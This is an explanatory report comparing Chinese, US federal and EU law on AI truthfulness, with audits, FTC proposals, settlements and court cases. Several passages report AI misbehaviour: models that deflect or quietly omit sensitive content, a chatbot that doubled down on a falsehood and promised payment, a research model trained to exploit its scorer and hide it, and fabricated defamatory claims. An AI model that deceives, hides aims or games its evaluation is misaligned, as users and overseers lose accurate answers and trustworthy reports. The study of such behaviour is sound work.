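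The limit on refusals also allows a model to avoid a whole subject. A provider needs only 20 questions on each subject in its set of 500, so a sample of 300 will contain about 12 on Chinese history. A model could refuse all 12 and still pass, with a refusal rate of 4%, provided it answered nearly all the other questions, correctly or not.

A service that misses a threshold can still reach the market, because the provider can use the report it files to explain the failure and how it plans to fix it. The officials who read that report decide what happens next.

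### What the national standard changed

In April 2025 China turned the requirements into a recommended national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect that November. Companies have a strong reason to follow the standard because it supports the filing process. Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and other companies helped draft it.

The numbers stayed the same, but the standard adds instructions for assessors. They assess safety by sampling the model's answers and calculating a pass rate, but they assess accuracy by reading the provider's technical documents to check that measures to improve it exist. A provider could therefore pass the accuracy assessment by describing a fact-checking tool that catches almost no errors.

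Under the standard, providers should use those measures to bring a model's output closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". This works well for a fact like the boiling point of water. But on a disputed subject, "mainstream perception" measures agreement with other people, and the standard doesn't specify whose perception counts. Where the state supervises the media, the official account strongly influences what is mainstream.

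The 2024 document had one sentence relevant to honesty. It told providers to be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans, but included no test for deception. The national standard leaves out the chapter that contained this sentence.

### What auditors found

Most published audits of Chinese models concern politics. NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sources, has run several. In early 2025, it tested DeepSeek's chatbot on 15 false claims, five each from Chinese, Russian and Iranian sources. The chatbot repeated false claims in 35% of its responses and took the Chinese government's perspective in 60%, including some that didn't repeat the false claim.

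That July, *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit* (Lin and Sadeghi, 2025) reported on five Chinese models. NewsGuard tested them with ten false claims from state-affiliated media, according to The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models*. The models repeated the claims or failed to correct them 60% of the time, in both English and Mandarin. One statement NewsGuard objected to was that Taiwan is part of China, which is more a position in a dispute over sovereignty than a simple factual error.

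The latest audit, Lin and Blachez's *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (2026), found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China false claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The audit again used only ten claims, according to Mediaweek's *Study* (2026). The difference came mainly from Chinese chatbots declining to answer. A model that declines is not untruthful by the definition of Evans and colleagues, because it hasn't stated a falsehood, but the user still doesn't get the correction.

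Academic studies have tried to separate AI models' caution about falsehoods from their caution about politics. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) compared how often 19 models would help with harmless political claims and with claims critical of China that appear in mainstream Western reporting. Ten of the models helped almost as often with the critical claims, with a drop of less than 10 percentage points. The study found that political censorship explained part of the caution of models from two Chinese developers, and it concluded that such a model "filters by political sensitivity, not by falsehood".

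*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) is more relevant to honesty. It tested DeepSeek's R1 model in Mandarin on 646 politically sensitive topics and 20 harmless ones. For some topics, the service returned only an error message. In other cases, sensitive material appeared in the model's written reasoning but was omitted from its final answer or reworded. A test for honesty should look for such mismatches, although written reasoning is imperfect evidence.

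Less visible methods may also be replacing refusals. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese-developed models questioned in Chinese often deflect, for instance by sending the user to official channels. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a similar change in models that interpret images, which answer but present the subject in a way that suits the state. The 5% limit on refusals may encourage this, since providers must keep refusals low while also avoiding answers that offend. An omission may be harder for users to notice than a refusal.

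It is harder to show that the Measures caused all this. The study of image models reports that Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu compared nine models on 145 political questions and attributed the gap between Chinese and other models to the 2023 Measures and later enforcement campaigns. But the sources a model learns from or searches also affect its answers. In 2026, NewsGuard found chatbots citing Chinese and Russian state media, as well as fake news sites reportedly controlled by the Chinese government. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, cited one of these sites to support a false claim about a petition to impeach Taiwan's president.

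None of these audits measured how often Chinese models get everyday facts wrong, so they can't show whether the duty to improve accuracy has worked.

### Who gets punished for falsehoods

The Cyberspace Administration publishes lists of generative AI services that have completed their filing, but there appears to be no public list of those it has rejected. Sun and Zeng report that eleven companies had approval by early September 2023, less than a month after the Measures took effect. Angela Zhang notes that the authorities had earlier told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT, and that Apple removed more than 100 chatbot apps from its Chinese store shortly before the Measures applied. None of these decisions seems to have depended on how accurate the services were.

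The largest campaign began in April 2026. *Chinas Internetaufsicht zieht Bilanz der KI-Kampagne* (王, 2026) reports that the agency removed more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents, in the first phase. Its targets included unregistered models, weak safety reviews and inadequate content filters. It also took down nine open-source datasets. The second phase dealt with false information, among other things. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that by September the agency had removed 5.61 million items and acted against 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. The agency didn't publish how many of those items were false and how many were violent, vulgar or harmful to children.

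When the authorities describe individual cases, the person punished is nearly always a user. Zan Lingxiao recommended roughly this approach in 2023. Global Times' *China’s MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026) includes a man named Ma who now faces criminal proceedings for making a video of a glass-bottomed tourist bridge collapsing. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) covers 14 cases, most of which ended in administrative penalties. In one, a man falsely claimed that a car company's genuine video was made with AI.

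A court has considered what a provider owes a user when the model itself produces the error. In a case that became public in January 2026, a man named Liang asked a chatbot about a university and received false information about one of its campuses. When he objected, the chatbot generated replies insisting that the information was correct, promising him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggesting that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

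The judges dismissed his claim. They held that a chatbot can't make a promise on its company's behalf and that the company was liable only if it had been at fault. The company had warned users that answers might be wrong and had used common techniques to improve accuracy, such as having the model look up sources. For ordinary inaccuracy, the judges required reasonable precautions but not a correct answer, though they expected far more of providers where the law prohibits the content outright.

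### A sensible retreat or a substitution

Those who consider the final Measures a sensible retreat can cite that judgment. A rule that every provider breaks every day lets officials punish whomever they like, so dropping "shall be true and accurate" made the law fairer as well as more practical. Doctors and engineers are also held responsible for carelessness more than for every bad result. Liang's case shows that the duty does require something of providers, because a company that had given no warnings and made no effort to improve accuracy might have lost.

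On the other reading, official acceptability has replaced truth. The strongest evidence is the 90% pass rate. A language model can't be perfectly inoffensive or perfectly accurate. TC260 dealt with this for offensiveness by allowing a margin of error and testing the output, but for accuracy, assessors only have to check that measures exist. The technical difficulty of making a model truthful explains why the regulators gave up on perfect accuracy, but they could still have set a pass mark.

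This reading can be taken too far. The political aim was already present in the draft, which put socialist core values ahead of accuracy. The list of risks also covers some serious falsehoods, such as grossly wrong medical advice. The Measures mostly weakened the accuracy duty, by requiring effort where the draft had required a result. The technical requirements then substituted other properties for accuracy, since the only score a model's answers must reach depends mainly on those properties.

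China's regulators have mostly avoided becoming the official judge of truth that worried Evans and colleagues, because they don't judge ordinary facts. They could still add a useful test to the existing procedure without settling any political question, since questions about June 1989, for example, would presumably stay in the set that the model has to refuse. A provider could ask its model 1,000 questions about drug doses, tax deadlines and chemistry, ask each one again after the user has insisted on a wrong answer, and report the error rate.

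## Truthful in US federal policy

The US government now requires the language models it buys to be truthful, but it doesn't require anyone to measure how often they are wrong. President Trump introduced the requirement in July 2025. A year later the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, proposed holding AI companies to a related standard of accuracy when they sell to the public. It also proposed using that standard against state laws on discrimination.

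| Text | Who has to act | What has to be truthful or accurate | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14319, July 2025 | Agencies that buy language models | A model's answers to factual questions | Agency ends the contract and charges the vendor for removing the model |
| Memorandum M-26-04, December 2025 | The same agencies | The same answers | Agency ends the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a breach |
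| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | The FTC, among others | "Truthful outputs" that a state law might make companies alter | None for companies directly |
| FTC's proposed policy statement, July 2026 | Companies that market AI | The aims a system pursues, compared with what users expect | FTC brings a deception case |

### Truth-seeking

Trump's Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", tells agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. One of its examples of "woke" AI is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in pictures. The description fits an early version of Google's Gemini.

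Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, told agencies how to do this in memorandum M-26-04. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, repeats the order's definition of truth-seeking. Models must:

- be truthful when a user asks for factual information or analysis
- prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity
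- acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory

Taken literally, the first duty is as impossible to meet as the "true and accurate" clause in China's 2023 draft. The narrower standard from Evans and colleagues covers only "negligent falsehoods" and would avoid this problem.

The duty to acknowledge uncertainty is the best part of the definition, and none of the Chinese rules has an equivalent. But it depends on the state of the evidence, while honesty depends on what the model itself represents as true. Suppose a caseworker asks which form a widow needs to claim a survivor's benefit. The answer is on a government website, but the model may never have learned it. An honest model would then express uncertainty. The memorandum's duty to acknowledge uncertainty doesn't apply, because reliable information is complete, although a wrong guess would breach the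 duty to be truthful.

Researchers can test whether a model's doubts match its mistakes. They group its answers by stated confidence and compare each group's confidence with the share it got right:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |share correct_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70 right, and another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 60 right, its calibration error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.1. A low calibration error makes the model's stated confidence useful to the caseworker, but it doesn't prove honesty, which also requires that the stated confidence match what the model represents internally.

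### What vendors have to supply

Before an agency buys a model, it must ask the vendor for four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, known risks and test results
- resources for users, such as tutorials
- a way for users to report outputs that break the principles, for which a general inbox is enough

A card often includes benchmark scores, but Vought's memorandum doesn't require them. They are on a second list of items that agencies may request if they need more information. The list includes scores for bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy on ambiguous and straightforward questions, and this is the memorandum's only mention of honesty. An agency can also ask about the model's standing instructions (its "system prompt"), its safety filters, and any changes the vendor made to comply with another government's rules,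 such as those of the EU or a US state.

The contract must address compliance with both principles. Vought wants agencies to make the relevant requirements "material" to payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a breach. A vendor that knowingly lied about meeting them might also face triple damages under the False Claims Act, a much older law on defrauding the government, though the memorandum doesn't mention that law.

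An agency that receives only the minimum would learn about false answers mainly from its users' complaints. Complaints will expose obvious mistakes, but a caseworker who believes a false answer won't report it. A vendor can therefore meet the minimum by supplying four documents or links, even if its model is often wrong in ways few people notice.

The memorandum doesn't apply to national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to follow it for those systems too. It expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

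### The Department of Energy's contract clause

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated 8 May, includes a standard clause for AI contracts.

The letter repeats the order's definition of truth-seeking, but the clause replaces it with a requirement that the contractor provide a system "oriented toward generating factual, grounded, and accurate outputs with documented limitations". Uncertainty therefore has to be acknowledged in the documentation rather than in the model's answers. The contractor can list the subjects on which the model is unreliable and supply a model that never expresses doubt. The contractor also guarantees only that it used "reasonably designed processes" to promote factual answers,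 much as Chinese providers have to take effective measures.

In other respects, the department goes well beyond the memorandum's minimum. Contractors must check every year that the system still complies and keep accuracy benchmark results for officials who ask. If officials report repeated errors, the contractor must take reasonable steps to fix them at its own expense. The department can withhold payment from a contractor that doesn't correct a serious breach in time.

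The letter also tells contracting officers to include "minimum accuracy and performance thresholds" when they invite bids. These could define truth-seeking more precisely than anything in the order does. For example, an officer could require a model to answer 950 of 1,000 questions about electrical safety rules correctly, a test that a contractor's model could fail. The department leaves the thresholds to each contract, though, and for now exempts the contracts under which outside organisations run most of its national laboratories.

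### From federal purchases to consumer protection

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, the day Vought issued his memorandum. The order's main purpose is to stop states from regulating AI in ways the administration opposes. It gave the FTC 90 days to explain when federal law overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models" (quoted in Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 7 July, nearly seven months after the order.

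The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision.

AI companies advertise their products as tools for solving problems, and the Commission interprets this as a partly implied promise that a system will give the best output the technology allows. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* reports that the Commission also cites one developer's finding that people accept AI answers without checking them more than 90% of the time. The Commission concludes that users reasonably expect truthful and accurate answers.

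Under the Federal Trade Commission's proposed policy, a company that secretly steers its AI system towards an aim other than accuracy is likely to deceive users, whatever its motive. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) lists the Commission's examples, which include adjusting factual answers to fit an ideology and avoiding politically sensitive topics without telling users. Mistakes caused by the limits of the technology don't count as deception, and neither does blocking illegal content.

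Disclosing the steering can cure the deception, because users who know about it no longer expect unsteered output. A sentence in the terms of service isn't enough. The further a system departs from what people expect, the more prominent the notice has to be.

Finally, the Commission argues that if a state law requires a company to deceive its customers, the law conflicts with Section 5, which overrides it. On this view, a company can't defend a hidden distortion by arguing that state law required it.

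On this theory, the Commission would enforce openness about a system's aims, even though it uses the word "accuracy". A developer whose chatbot is wrong a third of the time breaks no rule if it tried to make the chatbot accurate and didn't exaggerate its reliability. But a developer could break the rule by secretly training a chatbot to slant 1% of its answers, even if the rest were right.

A model free of secret steering is worth having. Chinese chatbots that deflect questions about June 1989 seem to fit the FTC's example of avoiding sensitive topics, at least if their developers offer them to Americans without disclosing the deflection. Safety researchers also worry about hidden aims, including ones the developer didn't intend. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to hide this, then asked four teams to work out what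 was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the only team without access to the model's internals and training data failed. The FTC would probably need similar access to prove secret steering, unless it found the plan in a company's emails.

### A tenant score in Colorado

The Commission's main example of a troublesome state law is Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI systems. Executive Order 14365 warned that the Act could "force AI models to produce false results", as Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) reports.

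Suppose a company sells landlords a program that predicts which applicants will pay their rent. The company finds that applicants' previous postcodes improve the predictions slightly but lower the scores of many Black applicants. To comply with Colorado's 2024 Act, it removes the postcodes, and accuracy in its own tests falls from 84% to 82%. In the Commission's view, the landlords expected the best available prediction and the company put another aim first. On that view, the company probably deceived the landlords if it didn't tell them, and complying with Colorado law doesn't excuse the deception.

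If the company clearly tells landlords that it left out postcodes to reduce discrimination, and that doing so lowered accuracy by two percentage points, it does not deceive them. The 2024 Act did not prohibit such a notice, so the company could have obeyed both laws. The Commission's own remedy, disclosure, therefore removes most of the conflict on which its argument against the state law depends.

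The example was also out of date, because Colorado had repealed the Act in May 2026, seven weeks before the FTC announced its proposal. The Act had not yet taken effect. Holland & Knight (2026) links the change to federal opposition and a lawsuit. The replacement, SB 26-189, applies from 1 January 2027 unless a challenge by xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). It covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, in areas such as jobs, housing and credit. Lawmakers removed the duty to prevent discrimination but kept duties to document the tools and notify the people affected (DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation (ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI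 Act With New Framework*).

The Commission knew about the revision and argued that it made little difference, because developers could still be liable when their customers discriminate. It was referring to a section that divides responsibility between developer and customer when someone sues under existing discrimination law. Under that section, the developer is responsible only for uses it intended, marketed, configured or otherwise provided for.

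Under the new law, the company doesn't have to remove the postcodes, though it might do so to avoid being sued. The Commission's theory therefore depends on the law pressuring the company to remove them rather than requiring it to. Arnold & Porter suggest the Commission might argue that federal law can also override a state law that is an obstacle to the federal law's purpose, and that Colorado's law may make hidden distortion more likely. But many laws give companies a reason to deceive. A state tax on sugar gives drinks makers a reason to understate the sugar in their products, and the federal ban on deception doesn't override the tax.

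The word "truthful" fits this example badly. A score of 60 is a prediction, and one tenant's missed rent doesn't make it false. The only way to test such scores is to compare many of them with what happened later, and that comparison may be unfair if landlords were quicker to record late payments by Black tenants.

The National Consumer Law Center argues in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* that reducing bias doesn't always make a system less accurate. In 2023 the FTC itself took action against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, especially women and people of colour. A system that made fewer of those mistakes would have been fairer and more accurate.

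### Objections and the Commission's case

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation make the fullest free speech objection in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026). They argue that no language model has a neutral original state that a developer could restore. After learning from a huge body of text, a model needs further training to become useful, and people have to choose which answers to reward. The groups consider these choices protected speech, like a newspaper's decisions about what to print. They also object to the remedy, which would make a company announce that it had put ideology ahead of accuracy. They regard such a statement as a confession more than a fact about the product. They would accept some factual disclosures, such as publishing a model's system prompt.

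The groups also doubt that the Commission would be even-handed. The Commission's examples of distortion include "equity" and correcting "historical injustices", which are causes of the political left. The groups point out that the government took no action against xAI when its chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after an update, although xAI markets Grok as "truth-seeking". In the 2025 order on "woke AI", Trump had written that the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market.

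EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) focus on the states, arguing that only Congress can override their AI laws and that its attempts have failed. EPIC adds that consumers expect companies to obey the law, so a company that adjusts a system to comply with a discrimination law is pursuing an aim they expect. This argument works well for tenants, who would hardly expect illegal discrimination. It is weaker for the landlord who pays for the score, because he can't tell how a company changed the predictions just from knowing that it obeys the law.

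Groups that usually oppose AI regulation were critical too. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, agrees that differing state laws are a burden, but its *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) warns against "algorithmic speech policing" by the federal government. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) knows of no state AI law that prevents a company from also complying with Section 5. It also doubts that AI companies promised users as much as the Commission thinks. OpenAI, for instance, tells users that accuracy "will never reach 100%", and courts might treat Grok's "truth-seeking" slogan as mere sales talk.

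A disclaimer that answers may be wrong doesn't tell users that the company made some of them wrong on purpose. On free speech, Arnold & Porter expect the FTC to argue that it targets misleading commercial statements, which the Constitution doesn't protect, and leaves editorial judgment alone. That argument would work against a company that advertises a politically neutral chatbot and secretly trains it to favour one party. ICLE and the three free speech groups accept that the FTC can act when a company misdescribes its product. The argument is weaker against a company that promised nothing specific, because the FTC then has to infer the promise. Its critics note that it cites no survey of what users expect.

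The claim about state law is the weakest part. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* calls a policy statement the least binding tool the FTC has. The free speech groups cite a close precedent from another agency. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission issued a policy statement on open internet access, and three years later it tried to enforce it against the cable company Comcast. A federal appeals court threw out the agency's order in 2010 because a policy statement doesn't give an agency any power that Congress hasn't given it.

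Both sitting commissioners voted to publish the proposal, according to the FTC (2026), and the public could comment until 31 July. Spencer Fane thought a final version might come by the autumn, but none seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the theory remains a proposal and no court has tested it. Even so, a company may change its model to avoid an expensive investigation.

### Ordinary deception cases

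The FTC and the states could already deal with false claims about accuracy more simply, by asking a company for the evidence behind its own number. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the Commission's earlier AI work was largely about such claims.

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI system had written a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. In April 2025, the FTC alleged that independent testing had found the tool only 53% accurate on general-purpose text, barely better than a coin toss. Workado had said that it developed the tool with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. According to the FTC, the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing effectively.

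The Commission finalized its settlement with Workado that August. The company may not make claims about how well such products work unless it has reliable evidence when it makes them. It paid no fine, but it had to email customers about the settlement and must send the FTC compliance reports for several years.

Texas reached a similar settlement in September 2024 with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarised patients' conditions for hospital staff. At least four large Texas hospitals used it. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. After an investigation under the state's consumer protection law, Attorney General Ken Paxton alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled the hospitals. He did not announce an alternative figure, and Pieces denied doing anything wrong.

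A rate that low is hard to prove. If the true rate of severe errors is p, the chance of finding none in n summaries is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 100,000, a company would therefore need about 300,000 summaries with no severe errors. Someone with medical training would have to check each one against the patient's record.

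Under the settlement, which imposed no fine, Pieces must either explain what any such figure means and how the company calculated it, or hire an independent auditor and keep its marketing consistent with the auditor's findings. It must also tell customers about its products' known limitations and potentially harmful uses.

In both cases the authorities treated accuracy as something measurable and enforced it, without having to decide what a neutral answer would look like or what users expect without saying so. California's suit against OpenAI also relies partly on the company's own assurances about its safety testing.

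This approach doesn't work against a company that makes no specific claim. Workado would have been much harder to pursue if it had called its tool "highly accurate", and a developer that publishes no error rate can't be caught exaggerating it. A large customer can solve this problem by demanding a number before it buys. The Texas settlement shows why the customer also needs a definition, because "severe hallucination" could mean an invented allergy, a missed one, or only an error that harmed a patient. With a definition, a hospital's doctors could check a few thousand summaries and see whether they contained too many severe errors for the claim to be believable.

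## Accuracy in EU law

Workado and Pieces Technologies chose to advertise an accuracy figure. Once its postponed rules apply, the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to declare one. EU law has few other accuracy requirements. A separate rule covers the accuracy of personal data, and national courts protect people and companies against damaging falsehoods, but a chatbot that tells a pupil the wrong date for a battle breaks none of these rules.

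### An appropriate level of accuracy

In 2019, the EU's expert group described accuracy as the ability to make correct judgements. If a system could not avoid occasional errors, the group wanted it to indicate how likely they were. The AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", and its instructions must declare that level and the metrics used (European Commission, *Article 15*). A doctor who reads the instructions learns how often the system is wrong on average, but not how likely it is to be wrong about a particular patient.

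The article sets no minimum level of accuracy. According to the European Commission's *Recital 74*, the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the Act doesn't clearly define accuracy. The Commission is supposed to encourage benchmarks, but for now providers largely choose their own metrics.

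That choice can change which product looks better. Suppose a hospital wants software to identify emergency patients who need a doctor immediately, which the Act lists as a high-risk use. Two companies test their programs on the records of the same 1,000 patients, 50 of whom needed one immediately.

| Result | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged as urgent | 30 | 120 |
| Urgent patients among those flagged | 25 | 45 |
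| Accuracy (share of all 1,000 patients sorted correctly) | 97% | 92% |
| Recall (share of the 50 urgent patients found) | 50% | 90% |
| Precision (share of flagged patients who were urgent) | 83% | 37.5% |

Program A is more accurate than Program B but leaves half the urgent patients in the waiting room. A program that never flagged anyone would be right about 950 patients, and its 95% accuracy would also be higher than Program B's. Recall is probably the more important metric here, though a crowded hospital might struggle with the 75 patients Program B wrongly sends to the front of the queue.

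The article requires makers to declare the "relevant" metrics, so an authority could object if the maker of Program A declared only the 97%, but it would have to argue this case by case. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance guide from a German research institute, lists whether accuracy thresholds are suitable among the questions that need to be assessed in context.

All three metrics also depend on who decided that those 50 patients were urgent. As *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) points out, machine learning researchers typically define "ground truth" by reference to a dataset. If the nurses who wrote the records often underrated chest pain in women, a program that repeats their mistake scores higher than one that corrects it. The Act's rules on data require providers to look for such biases, but the declared figure wouldn't reveal them.

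Article 15 doesn't apply to an ordinary chatbot, because general conversation isn't a high-risk use. The Act's rules for general-purpose models don't require a model's answers to be true either.

### False statements about people

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers chatbots when they process information about living people. Under Article 5(1)(d), personal data must be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Companies must take every reasonable step to erase or correct without delay any data that are inaccurate, "having regard to the purposes for which they are processed".

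The rule suits a database, where a bank can correct a customer's date of birth by changing one entry, but a language model has no such entry. ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner. He asked OpenAI to stop this, and the company told him it was impossible, according to Fortune (2024). His organisation, noyb, complained to the Austrian data protection authority in April 2024 about the wrong date and OpenAI's failure to disclose where it came from.

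The second complaint concerns a much worse error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role or criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It said he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year sentence. The story was false but included his real home town and the right number of sons. In its complaint to the Norwegian authority, noyb (2025) relied on the accuracy principle alone. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model, and suggested a fine.

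ChatGPT now searches the web when someone asks about a person and no longer repeats the story, as OpenAI said in its response, quoted in the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. But noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) argues that the false data may still be inside the model and that the GDPR applies to internal data too. It is unclear whether a model "contains" a sentence that it produces only when asked certain questions. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that language models don't store personal data at all, while the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, wants regulators to decide case by case.

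No authority is known to have decided either complaint. Both went to Ireland, because OpenAI has its EU base there. *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, noyb's log of the Schrems case, still listed it as pending in late 2025, and noyb listed the Holmen case as pending in November 2026.

The Irish Data Protection Commission has closed at least one other complaint about ChatGPT, which concerned access to data. Its *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) contains no finding on accuracy, but it helps to explain why correction is difficult. OpenAI told the complainant, who had gone through the Dutch authority, that its training data has no index by person. OpenAI said it could search for the complainant's email address, and had found no trace of it, but couldn't find everything the data included about one individual.

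### What the task force concluded

The European Data Protection Board set up a task force on ChatGPT in April 2023, and the task force reported in May 2024. Its members accepted that OpenAI processes personal data to train a model, not necessarily to provide accurate information. The purpose matters because the GDPR measures accuracy against it. For example, a wrong date of birth is a serious defect in a medical record but not in a novel.

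However, the task force thought users were likely to take ChatGPT's answers as accurate. It wanted OpenAI to explain that the text may be "biased or made up", but said such warnings are "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*. The task force therefore rejected the disclaimer as a complete defence, but it didn't set an acceptable error rate or decide any complaint. National investigations were still open, and Reuters' *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards* (2024) presents the findings as a common denominator among the authorities.

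### The Italian fine

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily restricted ChatGPT in March 2023, partly because some of its answers about people were false. The Garante lifted the restriction on several conditions, including that OpenAI let people in Italy have false data about them corrected or, if that was technically impossible, erased.

In December 2024 the Garante announced a fine of €15 million. The Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) bases it on five other findings:

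- OpenAI had not notified the Garante of a data breach.
- It could not show that it had identified a legal basis for training on personal data before it began.
- It had not properly informed people about its use of their data.
- It had no system for checking users' ages.
- It had not carried out an information campaign as ordered.

The Garante had also charged OpenAI with breaching the accuracy principle. OpenAI replied that no one can make a language model 100% accurate, that it had always warned users not to treat ChatGPT as an accurate source, and that it kept improving the model. The Garante considered the legal question far from resolved. Because OpenAI's safeguards were still changing, the Garante treated the alleged breach as still under way when the company's Irish subsidiary became its recognised EU base in February 2024. The Irish authority then took the lead under the GDPR's "one-stop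 shop", so the Garante sent it this part of the file.

The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. The judge held that the Garante should have sent the whole case to Ireland, including breaches that were already complete, because it had not reached a final decision by February 2024. She did not rule on OpenAI's other arguments. Citing the €15 million as a penalty for hallucinations is a mistake, because the Garante never imposed such a penalty and the court did not consider whether it could have.

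### Court rulings on false chatbot statements

German judges have acted faster, using national law on reputation. In August 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok replied to a user on X that Campact, a campaigning association, got a large share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state funds. Hamburg's regional court banned xAI from repeating the claim, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach (LG Hamburg, 2025).

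The judges treated the claim as false because xAI had to substantiate it and offered nothing to support it. They found that readers would take Grok's posts seriously because Grok described its statements as fact-based. They also found that xAI had adopted the claim as its own by presenting it on Grok's account.

LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, reached a similar result against Google on 28 May. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had linked a publishing house and its subsidiary to scams and subscription traps. The publishers said Google had confused them with unrelated companies. They couldn't use the GDPR, which protects only human beings, and the court found that under the AI Act they could only complain to an authority. They won most of their case under the German law that protects companies' reputations.

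The Munich court treated the overview as Google's own content, so Google lost the protection that EU law gives search engines and hosts of other people's material. In a 2013 case about Google's autocomplete suggestions, Germany's highest civil court had held the company liable only once it knew of a violation. The Munich judges declined to apply that limit. According to PPC Land, they reasoned that Google can check an overview against its sources without contacting anyone. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, considers the court's theory of liability unusual, though the falsehood itself was ordinary.

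Both rulings are interim injunctions, and Google said it would appeal, according to Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026). The courts banned particular claims about particular organisations but did not order any company to make its model truthful, so the same chatbot may still invent court cases or chemical formulas.

### A legal duty to tell the truth

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell want to close this gap. Their paper *Do Large Language Models Have a Legal Duty to Tell the Truth?* (2024) addresses answers that sound confident and helpful but contain small errors, misleading references or one-sided information. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) adopts their term for such answers, "careless speech", meaning harmful output produced without malicious intent. A single invented footnote does little damage, but Wachter and colleagues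 argue that millions of them gradually degrade science, education and the facts that citizens of a democracy share.

"Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?" examined EU human rights law, the AI Act and the rules on platforms and product liability, and found only limited duties of truth in particular sectors. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that wrong advice doesn't make a newspaper a defective product. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to treat rheumatic pain with grated horseradish for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice injured her skin. New product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, cover software and AI, but it is uncertain whether a false answer alone would count as a defect.

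Wachter and colleagues therefore propose that providers of language models should have a duty to bring their models closer to the truth. They draw on the duties of scientists, teachers, archives and libraries, and on the autocomplete case. They want open, democratic processes to shape how providers do this.

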